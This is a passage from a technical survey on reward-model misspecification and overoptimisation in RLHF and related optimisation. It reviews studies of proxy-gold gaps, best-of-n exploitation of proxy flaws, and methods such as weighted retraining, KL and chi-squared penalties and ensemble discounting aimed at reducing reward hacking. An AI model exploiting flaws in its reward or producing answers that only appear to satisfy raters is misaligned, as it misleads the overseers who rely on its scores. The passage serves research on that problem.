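The starting model's answers are acceptable 74.3% of the time. Over those answers, the correlation between proxy and true reward is 0.88, which looks excellent. But the worst answer has the highest proxy score. Gans considers training that multiplies each answer's starting probability by the exponential of its proxy score divided by a penalty, and shows that acceptance falls towards 40% as the penalty approaches zero. Intermediate penalties give the full path:

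| Divergence | Predicted gain | True gain | True acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.82 |
| 0.55 | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.86 |
| 0.91 | 0.07 | 0.04 | 0.78 |
| 2.30 | 0.08 | -0.19 | 0.55 |
| 3.91 (limit) | 0.09 | -0.34 | 0.40 |

At first, training mainly replaces answer 2 with answer 1, and the proxy understates the improvement. Later, it replaces answer 1 with answer 3, and true acceptance falls sharply while the predicted gain barely changes. The policy can therefore still be changing when the proxy score is steady.

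### More labels

Gao and colleagues did not find a clear rule for the number of labels. Aouad and colleagues looked for one using a gold model with 70 billion parameters, built on Llama, and proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from a different family, Qwen3. They increased the number of comparisons, M, from 600 to 300,000 by adding prompts, each with 300 comparisons. They then measured the highest gold score that best-of-n reached on 128 new prompts, with up to 8,192 answers per prompt.

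The peak rose in line with the square root of log M. For the smallest proxy, this formula explained 99.2% of the variation between training runs, compared with 80.3% for the square root of M and 57.1% for M itself. Log M did almost as well, at 99.0%, but fitted significantly worse for the two larger proxies. The pattern held when the researchers drew the labels at random from the Bradley-Terry model, which changed a third of them. This growth is very slow, since raising M from 600 to 300,000 comparisons increases the square root of log M by only 40%.

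The theory behind the formula predicts such slow progress even without misspecification. Aouad and colleagues treat the true rewards of different answers as independent draws from a normal distribution. M comparisons can provide information about at most 2M answers, and the best of 2M normal draws lies only about sqrt(2 log 2M) standard deviations above the mean. In their construction, the proxy score is the expected true reward given the comparisons, so the plug-in estimate is right on average at every M. The formula describes how good the policy can become, but not how wrong the estimate is.

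### Separating misfit from scarce labels

To learn which part of the error more labels would remove, a researcher can vary the proxy's size and the number of labels together and record the proxy-gold gap for each combination. These invented figures show the pattern to look for:

| Comparisons | Gap with a small proxy | Gap with a large proxy |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| 100,000 | 0.63 | 0.17 |
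| 1,000,000 | 0.60 | 0.11 |

At 10,000 comparisons, the two proxies have similar gaps. With more comparisons, the small proxy's gap levels off near 0.6. This remaining gap is its misspecification bias, which only a different model class or training procedure would reduce. Most of the large proxy's gap at 10,000 comparisons came from having too few labels. Distinguishing these two causes requires more than a single row or column of the table.

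Gao and colleagues ran best-of-n with every combination of proxy size and label count, but they mainly analysed the gold scores, which show which proxy produces the better policy. Splitting the error into components also requires the proxy scores, on a common scale. Training does not fix that scale when the labels always favour the response with the higher gold score, because a proxy that ranks every pair correctly can keep improving its fit by spreading its scores further apart. Gao and colleagues therefore rescaled the proxies after training, using labels that reflected the gold model's confidence. Without such a step, part of the gap between proxy and gold scores would depend on how long the proxy had trained.

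Each combination in the table also produces a different policy, so splitting the error for one policy still requires rescoring that policy's answers with proxies trained on more labels, as in the simulation test.

### Misfit that a gold model hides

In these experiments, a gold model gives each answer one score, and the labels are derived from those scores. The underlying preferences therefore cannot be cyclic or come from a mixture of annotators. As a result, the experiments measure misfit due to the network and training procedure, but not misfit due to the Bradley-Terry form.

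They may also understate the first kind. In the 2022 experiment, the gold model and the proxies all used the GPT-3 architecture, and a flaw they share adds nothing to the gap. Gao and colleagues warn that correlation between reward models might keep their results from transferring to real settings. Taking the gold model from another family, as Aouad and colleagues did, reduces this problem, but the two families may still have learned from much of the same text.

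Like the stand-in reward in the molecule experiment, the gold model can score unusual answers wrongly, which makes the measured decline too steep or too shallow. Gao and colleagues say their main limitation is that they don't account for possible mismatches between labels and what people want. For example, an annotator may choose an answer that only appears to do what they intended.

### Errors among the best answers

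Optimisation concentrates on high-scoring answers, so errors there should matter most. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, make this exact under simple assumptions. They measure an answer's true quality by its rank among the starting model's answers, from 0 to 1, so that average quality equals the win rate against the starting model. The proxy uses the same range of scores but assigns some of them to the wrong answers. The trained model reweights answers by the exponential of the proxy score divided by a penalty b, which gives a true win rate of

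[integral from 0 to 1 of q(u) exp(u/b) du] / [b(exp(1/b) - 1)],

where q(u) is the true quality of an answer with proxy score u. The exponential gives high-scoring answers most of the weight. The divergence depends only on b, and so does the average proxy score. Two proxies with completely different errors therefore report the same value for their policies.

The next table shows the formula's values for two faulty proxies. The first reverses the order of the top half of answers and ranks the rest correctly. The second ranks the top tenth correctly and reverses the order of the rest.

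| Divergence | Win rate according to either proxy | True win rate, top half reversed | True win rate, only top tenth correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 0.58 | 0.56 | 0.47 |
| 0.31 | 0.72 | 0.62 | 0.46 |
| 1.30 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.64 |
| 2.40 | 0.97 | 0.53 | 0.93 |
| 3.61 | 0.99 | 0.51 | 0.99 |

The first proxy produces a typical overoptimisation curve, and its estimate ends up almost 0.5 too high. The second scores nine tenths of all answers wrongly, yet its estimate becomes nearly exact under strong optimisation. The second proxy would look far worse than the first on ordinary held-out pairs. The theory assumes that answers of equal quality always get equal proxy scores, but real proxy scores scatter around the true values, so some mediocre answers will get top scores by chance.

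Zhang and colleagues also ran a training experiment with rubrics, which are weighted checklists that a model uses to grade answers. They refined the rubrics by asking GPT-4.1 what distinguished two answers, taken from either a good model or a better one. They then trained an 8-billion-parameter model against the rubrics and compared its answers with those of a stronger version of the same model.

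| Rubric | Win rate, general | Win rate, health | Win rate, finance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written from the prompt alone | 31.3% | 21.7% | 37.2% |
| Refined on one pair of good answers | 33.5% | 22.4% | 39.1% |
| Refined on one pair of better answers | 36.8% | 26.5% | 42.2% |
| Refined on four diverse pairs of better answers | 39.7% | 34.4% | 49.6% |

Using a pair of better answers instead of a pair of good ones added three to four points in each field, as the theory predicts. GPT-4.1 both wrote the rubrics and judged the results, so the evaluation would not reveal errors in its judgement. The figures also measure the policy's quality, not the accuracy of the rubric's average score.

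### Harmless and helpful errors

*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) studies which reward errors slow the growth of true reward during policy-gradient training, the usual kind of reinforcement learning for language models. Unless an answer is truly among the best, an error in its proxy score is usually harmless if the score stays below the starting model's average, because training makes such answers less likely anyway. Errors on answers that the starting model almost never produces are also harmless, because they rarely come up in training.

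Some errors in a proxy reward help training find the best answer. Suppose the best answer has a true reward of 1, a mediocre one has 0.8 and all others have -1. If the mediocre answer starts out much more likely than the best one, training on the true reward moves almost all probability to the mediocre answer and can stall there for a very long time. Training on a proxy that wrongly scores the mediocre answer at -1 avoids this stall and moves probability directly to the best answer.

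A proxy error that helps the policy can still bias the estimate of its gain. Suppose the starting model gives the best answer 10% of the time, the mediocre one 30% and the others 60%. Its true average is -0.26, so a policy that always gives the best answer gains 1.26. Under the proxy, the starting average is -0.80 and the gain is 1.80. The policy is optimal, but its reported gain is 0.54 too high because the proxy underrates the starting model.

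Errors on rare answers are harmless only within a limit, and that limit matters for checking. In Shang and colleagues' proof, the threshold below which a starting probability counts as negligible shrinks exponentially with training time. In Gans's example, the bad answer had a starting probability of only 2%, but strong optimisation still made it dominant. Best-of-n can find rare answers quickly. If one answer in a thousand exploits a flaw in the proxy and gets the top score, best-of-1,000 will return such an answer 63% of the time.

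Shang and colleagues also tested how well a reward model's ranking accuracy predicts the result of training. They trained four language models with each of 13 reward models and measured the improvement, treating another reward model, ArmoRM, as the truth. The rank correlation between accuracy and true improvement was below 0.4 and sometimes negative. Ignoring rankings that their theory classes as harmless usually raised the correlation, but it remained below 0.4, so ranking accuracy is a poor guide even to which reward model will produce the better policy.

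### Forecasts from expert scores

Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, used a stronger language model as the expert. In one setting, Qwen3-8B wrote short stories and Claude Opus 4.1 scored them from 0 to 100. In the other, Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote plans for alignment experiments and Claude Opus 4.5 scored them. In both, the proxy was the weaker model itself, grading with the expert's instructions.

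Training against the proxy raised the expert's scores at first, then lowered them within a few hundred steps. Training directly on the expert's scores improved the stories by 39 points and the plans by 18. Training on the proxy, even when stopped near the peak, improved the stories by about 3 points and the plans by about 7, which is 8% and 39% of those gains.

Ye and Benton then tried to forecast the expert's scores without waiting for the result of each update. At every step they calculated which direction of change in the model's weights would raise the expert's score, and how far the actual update moved in that direction. They added up these small predicted changes to forecast the whole run. The forecast was too high, predicting gains at the great majority of steps even while the expert's scores were falling. At one sharp drop, around step 560, it correctly predicted a decline but greatly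 underestimated its size.

The forecast failed because it assumed that the next policy would differ only slightly and smoothly from the current one. Misfit in the proxy was not the cause, since the forecast used the expert's own scores for the model's current answers. Ye and Benton suggest that quality improves gradually but can collapse suddenly when answers become incoherent or far too long. They did only one or two training runs per method, but the result is a reason to score a policy's own answers instead of extrapolating from an earlier checkpoint.

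### Measurements against people

The main curves above all use a model as the source of truth. Aouad and colleagues leave tests with human preferences to future work, and Ye and Benton used versions of Claude as experts. Some other studies come closer to human judgement. Zhang and colleagues also used a health benchmark with expert-curated grading criteria. The score rose from 0.300 with the initial rubrics to 0.351 with the most refined ones, though refining them with one pair of good answers lowered it to 0.291. Gopalan and colleagues tested a corrected version of DPO on held-out human preferences, where it did better than the original. Both studies compare methods, but neither compares a reward model's predicted gain with the gain that people perceive.

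Developers could make that comparison with a small labelled audit. For each prompt in a random sample, annotators would compare an answer from the trained model with one from the starting model, without knowing which model wrote which. The Bradley-Terry formula converts the difference in the two answers' proxy scores into a predicted probability that the trained model wins. The average of these probabilities minus the observed win rate estimates the error. With 400 prompts, the observed win rate has a margin of error of about 5 percentage points, which is small enough to detect the larger errors in the tables above. The audit also covers misfit from the Bradley-Terry form, which cannot be detected with a gold model that gives each answer a single score.

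## Reducing the bias and what it costs

An analyst who finds a large misspecification bias can change the predictor, its training, or the policy. Some changes make the estimate J(pi, f^) more accurate, some raise the policy's true value J*(pi), and a few do both. A change can also improve one and worsen the other.

### A richer predictor

The obvious remedy is to use a model class that can represent the true reward. In the four-action example, adding an x^2 term removes the misfit. With enough data, the optimiser picks x = 2 instead of x = 3, so the policy's true value rises from 3 to 4 and the estimate is correct.

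The usual price is more sampling error. With a label noise of standard deviation 1, the fitted reward at x = 3 has these properties:

| Model class | Misfit at x = 3 | Sampling variance at x = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Straight lines | 1.8 | 14.2/N |
| Quadratics | 0 | 8.9/N |
| A separate value for each action | 0 | 10/N |

Here the quadratic is better on both counts, because the line's misfit adds to its variance. Noisier labels can make the line slightly more accurate, even though it is misspecified. With 20 examples and a noise standard deviation of 5, the root mean squared error at x = 3 is about 3.2 for the line and about 3.3 for the quadratic.

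The last row of the table shows the most flexible predictor, which has a separate value for each action. It averages the outcomes at x = 3, as self-normalised IPW does. Larger problems rarely have enough data for this. For example, ten yes-or-no characteristics and 43 cities make 44,032 combinations, more than the number of refugees in the American data. The analyst must then regularise, and the penalty can itself create a stable false gain, as in the ridge example. If the predictor's input lacks relevant information, the analyst must also measure that information for the old examples.

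### Weighted training

If the class has to stay as it is, the analyst can make it fit best where the policy acts. Following Shimodaira, Kajino and colleagues train the predictor to minimise

average of w(x)^lambda × [f(x) - y]^2,

where w is the density ratio between policy and data. With lambda = 0 this is ordinary least squares. With lambda = 1 and correct weights, the fit minimises the squared error over the policy's own outputs. Values in between accept some bias in return for less variance.

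Suppose a policy in the four-action example chooses x = 3 half the time and otherwise follows past practice. Its true value is 2.5.

| lambda | Best-fitting line | Estimated value | Bias | Effective sample size per 100 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 + 1.40x | 3.40 | 0.90 | 100 |
| 0.5 | 0.79 + 1.01x | 2.82 | 0.32 | 76 |
| 1 | 0.90 + 0.80x | 2.50 | 0 | 31 |

Full weighting gives the right estimate, but the line still slopes upwards, so an optimiser would still choose x = 3 and the policy would be no better than before.

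The last column shows the drawback of weighting. As the policy moves away from the data, a few examples get nearly all the weight. In the molecule experiment, where the weights also had to be estimated, weighting improved the estimate only slightly.

Weighting wastes data when the model class is correct. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift* (2023) proves that, for a large set of well-specified problems, no method improves on the error rate of the ordinary unweighted fit, which doesn't need a bounded density ratio. In the example, an unweighted quadratic has a variance of 8.9/N at x = 3, while a fully weighted one has a variance of 10/N because it uses only the examples at x = 3. The same paper finds that weighting is optimal under certain worst-case forms of misspecification, provided the density ratio is bounded.

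Amortila and colleagues offer an alternative that does not require knowing the policy. Their regression method uses ideas from robust optimisation to avoid multiplying the misspecification error by the density ratio, and it still achieves the optimal statistical rate, but it does not remove the error of the class itself. In the example, the line with the smallest maximum error is 1 + x, which would reduce the bias at x = 3 from 1.8 to 1 and leave the choice of action unchanged.

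### Retraining as the policy moves

A weighted predictor is suited only to the policy that supplied the weights. For a policy that chooses x = 2 and x = 3 equally often, the weighted line is 6 - x, which passes through both true rewards and gives the policy its correct value of 3.5. If an optimiser then maximised this line, it would choose x = 0, where the predicted reward is 6 and the true reward is 0. This error of 6 is more than three times the original error of 1.8.

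The policy and the predictor depend on each other. To get round this, London and Joachims suggest weighting the predictor for an intermediate policy, in the hope that the final one will be close to it. Another approach is to change the policy in small steps and refit the predictor after each, which Fannjiang and Listgarten (2020) call autofocusing in *Autofocused oracles for model-based design*. They advise tracking the effective sample size and not retraining when it gets too small.

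They tested the idea on the design of superconductors, using boosted trees fitted to 21,263 known materials as the true reward. The simulated training data imitated the materials in the bottom 80% by critical temperature, and they flattened the weights with an exponent of 0.2. The table gives figures in kelvin for the designs that the predictor rated highest.

| Search algorithm | Median true temperature, fixed predictor | Same, retrained | Prediction error (root mean square), fixed | Same, retrained |
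|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conditioning by adaptive sampling | 51.5 | 76.4 | 17.2 | 12.9 |
| Design by adaptive sampling | 57.0 | 78.9 | 29.6 | 24.5 |
| Reward-weighted regression | 43.4 | 71.4 | 7.4 | 12.7 |
| Feedback method | 49.2 | 64.2 | 17.5 | 11.1 |
| Cross-entropy method | 34.5 | 67.0 | 148.3 | 29.4 |
| CMA-ES | 42.1 | 50.2 | 27,493 | 9,500 |

Retraining improved the designs under all six algorithms. It made the predictions more accurate under five, but under reward-weighted regression the error rose by 5 kelvin even as the median design improved by 28 kelvin. The prediction errors are known only because the experiment had a stand-in for the true values. Fannjiang and Listgarten define a gap between predicted and true performance that would certify an estimate, but say it is unclear how to estimate the gap.

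Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, apply weighted retraining to language models. They treat overoptimisation as covariate shift with a misspecified reward model. Every 100,000 training samples, they refit the reward model to the original comparisons, weighting each pair by the product of its two answers' density ratios. They then penalise divergence from the latest policy instead of the starting model. In a summarisation task with a one-billion-parameter model, the win rate against reference summaries, as judged by a gold reward model, was 73.6%, compared with 62.9% under standard training.

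The weights probably explain little of this gain. To control the variance, Ackermann and colleagues capped each weight at 10 and then raised it to the power 0.001. A pair at the cap counts about 0.2% more than a pair with a weight of 1, and a pair with a density ratio of one in a million counts about 1.4% less. Powers up to 0.03 gave win rates between 70% and 74%, with no steady trend. In a separate comparison, standard training won 59.6% of the time. Moving the reference point for the divergence penalty raised this to 67.5%, and the full method reached 71.7%. The last 4.2 points could come from the weights or from training the reward model afresh. These results come from single runs and measure the policy's quality, not the accuracy of the reward model's average score.

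### Staying near the data

A developer can also reduce the bias by keeping the policy close to the data. The simplest way is to follow the optimised policy with probability q and past practice otherwise. In the four-action example, this mixture has a reported value of 2 + 2.8q and a true value of 2 + q, so the bias is 1.8q. Halving q halves both the bias and the real gain, so the reported gain is still 2.8 times the real one.

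A divergence penalty works better here. If the developer maximises the predicted value minus b times the KL divergence from the data, the solution reweights the actions exponentially, as in Gans's example.

| Penalty b | Reported value | True value | Bias | True value of the mixture with the same reported value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.53 | 2.47 | 0.06 | 2.19 |
| 2 | 3.09 | 2.85 | 0.24 | 2.39 |
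| 1 | 3.96 | 3.18 | 0.78 | 2.70 |
| 0.5 | 4.62 | 3.10 | 1.51 | 2.94 |
| 0 (no penalty) | 4.80 | 3.00 | 1.80 | 3.00 |

The penalised policy does better than the mixture because it also shifts probability towards x = 2, the best action. At b = 1, its true value is higher than the unconstrained policy's and its bias is less than half as large. The developer could not find this setting from the reported value, because that keeps rising as the penalty falls.

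Limiting the chi-squared divergence is a safer way to keep the bias within a chosen size than limiting the KL divergence, because the chi-squared bound applies directly. If m is the root mean squared misfit over the data and B is the largest tolerable bias, a chi-squared divergence of at most (B/m)^2 is enough. With m = 0.92 and B = 0.5, this allows a divergence of 0.30, or a mixture with q = 0.18, whose actual bias is 0.33. A limit on the KL divergence protects much less against rare outputs. A policy that raises the probability of one output from one in a million to one in a hundred has a KL divergence of only 0.08, but its chi-squared divergence is 100, which allows a bias of up to ten times m.

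Computing a divergence can be expensive when the policy builds each output in many steps. Kajino and colleagues therefore use behaviour cloning, which trains a policy to imitate recorded actions. Their data contain finished molecules and no actions, but a chemist's molecule must have been made somehow, so one can often reconstruct a route to it. The policy then minimises

(its usual training loss) - nu × (average log-probability that it gives to the actions on those routes).

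A larger nu makes the policy more like the process that produced the data. Kajino and colleagues call this a heuristic because imitating the actions does not guarantee a small divergence between the resulting molecules.

Kajino and colleagues varied nu from 1/16 to 16 with 1,000 training examples. As nu increased, the misspecification bias tended to fall, and the policy's true performance fell too. The data came from a random policy, so imitating that policy completely would give up the whole gain from optimisation. They leave the choice of nu to the user, who must decide whether an accurate forecast or a potent molecule matters more.

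They still recommend a constraint of this kind as the main defence against misspecification. When the policy is close to the data, weighted training and the doubly robust correction can work, and a constraint may be unnecessary. When the policy is far from the data, the weights are too hard to estimate, so only the constraint is left. If the laboratory can measure some new molecules, it could instead begin with an unconstrained generator to explore, then become more conservative as it approaches the policy whose value it wants to report.

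### Penalising uncertain predictions

A penalty on distance treats all unfamiliar outputs alike. A more selective method trains an ensemble and subtracts a multiple k of the members' standard deviation from their average score. This steers the optimiser away from outputs where there is too little data to determine the prediction, so it mainly reduces the sampling part and the winner's curse. It can also reduce the misspecification bias if the misfit is large on the same outputs.

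Disagreement among an ensemble's members does not reveal misfit that they all share. In the four-action example, lines fitted to separate samples of 100 have a standard deviation of 0.38 at x = 3. Subtracting k = 2 standard deviations lowers the score there from 4.8 to about 4.05, which is still the highest score and above the true reward of 3. More data weaken the protection, because the fitted lines vary less. With samples of 10,000, the same penalty lowers the score only to 4.72. For x = 2 to score highest, k would have to be about 10 with the smaller samples and about 100 with the larger ones.

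Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, discounts rewards where disagreement is high either within an ensemble or among human annotators. The method reduced reward hacking by up to 93.6% in tests on small grid worlds and simulated robots. It relies on the explicit assumption that the expected size of the misspecification is bounded by a function that increases with both kinds of disagreement. A shared misfit violates this assumption, because the error can be large even where both kinds of disagreement are small.

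The grid-world test favoured the method. The annotators were simulated, and one of the three had noise with a standard deviation of 1.0 on the trap squares, where the agent could collect a deceptive reward, and 0.2 everywhere else. Disagreement was therefore typically almost three times as high on the traps. Real annotators may all be misled by the same flattering answer, and the penalty would then do nothing. Singha acknowledges that human feedback has biases that random noise does not capture. The ensemble also takes two to three times as much compute to train, and the discount can discourage useful exploration.

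### Policies that the data can evaluate

A developer can also accept that the predictor will be wrong and look for a policy whose value can be confirmed from recorded outcomes. *Beating the Winner's Curse via Inference-Aware Policy Optimization* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2025) proposes choosing policies by both their expected gain over past practice and their expected z-score in the later IPW test. The z-score is the gain divided by the standard error of its estimate, and about 2 is the usual threshold for statistical significance.

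The four-action example shows how much the z-score can vary between policies. With 100 logged cases:

| Policy | True gain over past practice | Expected z-score |
|---|---|---|
| Always x = 3 | 1.0 | 1.1 |
| x = 1, 2, 3 with probabilities 0.3, 0.4, 0.3 | 1.4 | 5.8 |

The log would almost certainly provide enough data to confirm the gain of the mixed policy, but probably not the gain from always choosing x = 3, because only about ten cases are relevant to that policy. Diluting the x = 3 policy with past practice would not help, because the gain and its standard error would shrink by the same factor.

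The true means and variances are unknown in practice, so the analyst trains a model on one part of the data and uses its predictions to calculate the policies that offer the best available trade-offs between the two criteria. The analyst then chooses one of these policies and evaluates it by IPW on outcomes that were not used to train the model. When there is one treatment and a control, each person's probability of treatment moves away from past practice in proportion to the predicted effect divided by the variance of its IPW estimate, until it reaches 0 or 1. The probability changes fastest for people whose effects are large and easy to measure. All the resulting policies are partly random except the one that maximises the predicted gain, which assigns everybody a definite treatment.

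Bastani and colleagues applied their procedure to a randomised trial of 22 text messages encouraging flu vaccination. They trained random forests on 474,667 patients and kept 203,429 for evaluation. The forests predicted that sending each patient the best message would raise vaccination by 20%. The IPW estimate of the increase was 3.5%, which was not statistically significant. A policy from their procedure had a similar estimated increase that was significant at the 95% level, and a more cautious policy, with half the increase, was significant at the 99% level. Under the cautious policy, the average patient's message was drawn at random from nine. These significance levels may be somewhat overstated, since the two policies appear to have been chosen for their results on the evaluation data, whereas the procedure calls for choosing one policy in advance.

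The forests' predictions were also far too high for the new policies. Inference-aware optimisation therefore leaves the plug-in estimate biased and replaces it with a test on real outcomes. The method needs known logging probabilities, enough held-out data and an organisation willing to assign people partly by chance. The organisation may also have to give up some expected gain to get a result it can verify.

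In a refugee simulation in the same paper, none of the policies passed the significance test when no placement could raise employment. When location had a small real effect that differed between refugees, the policy with the highest predicted gain also failed the test, but the procedure found policies with similar gains that passed at the 99% level.
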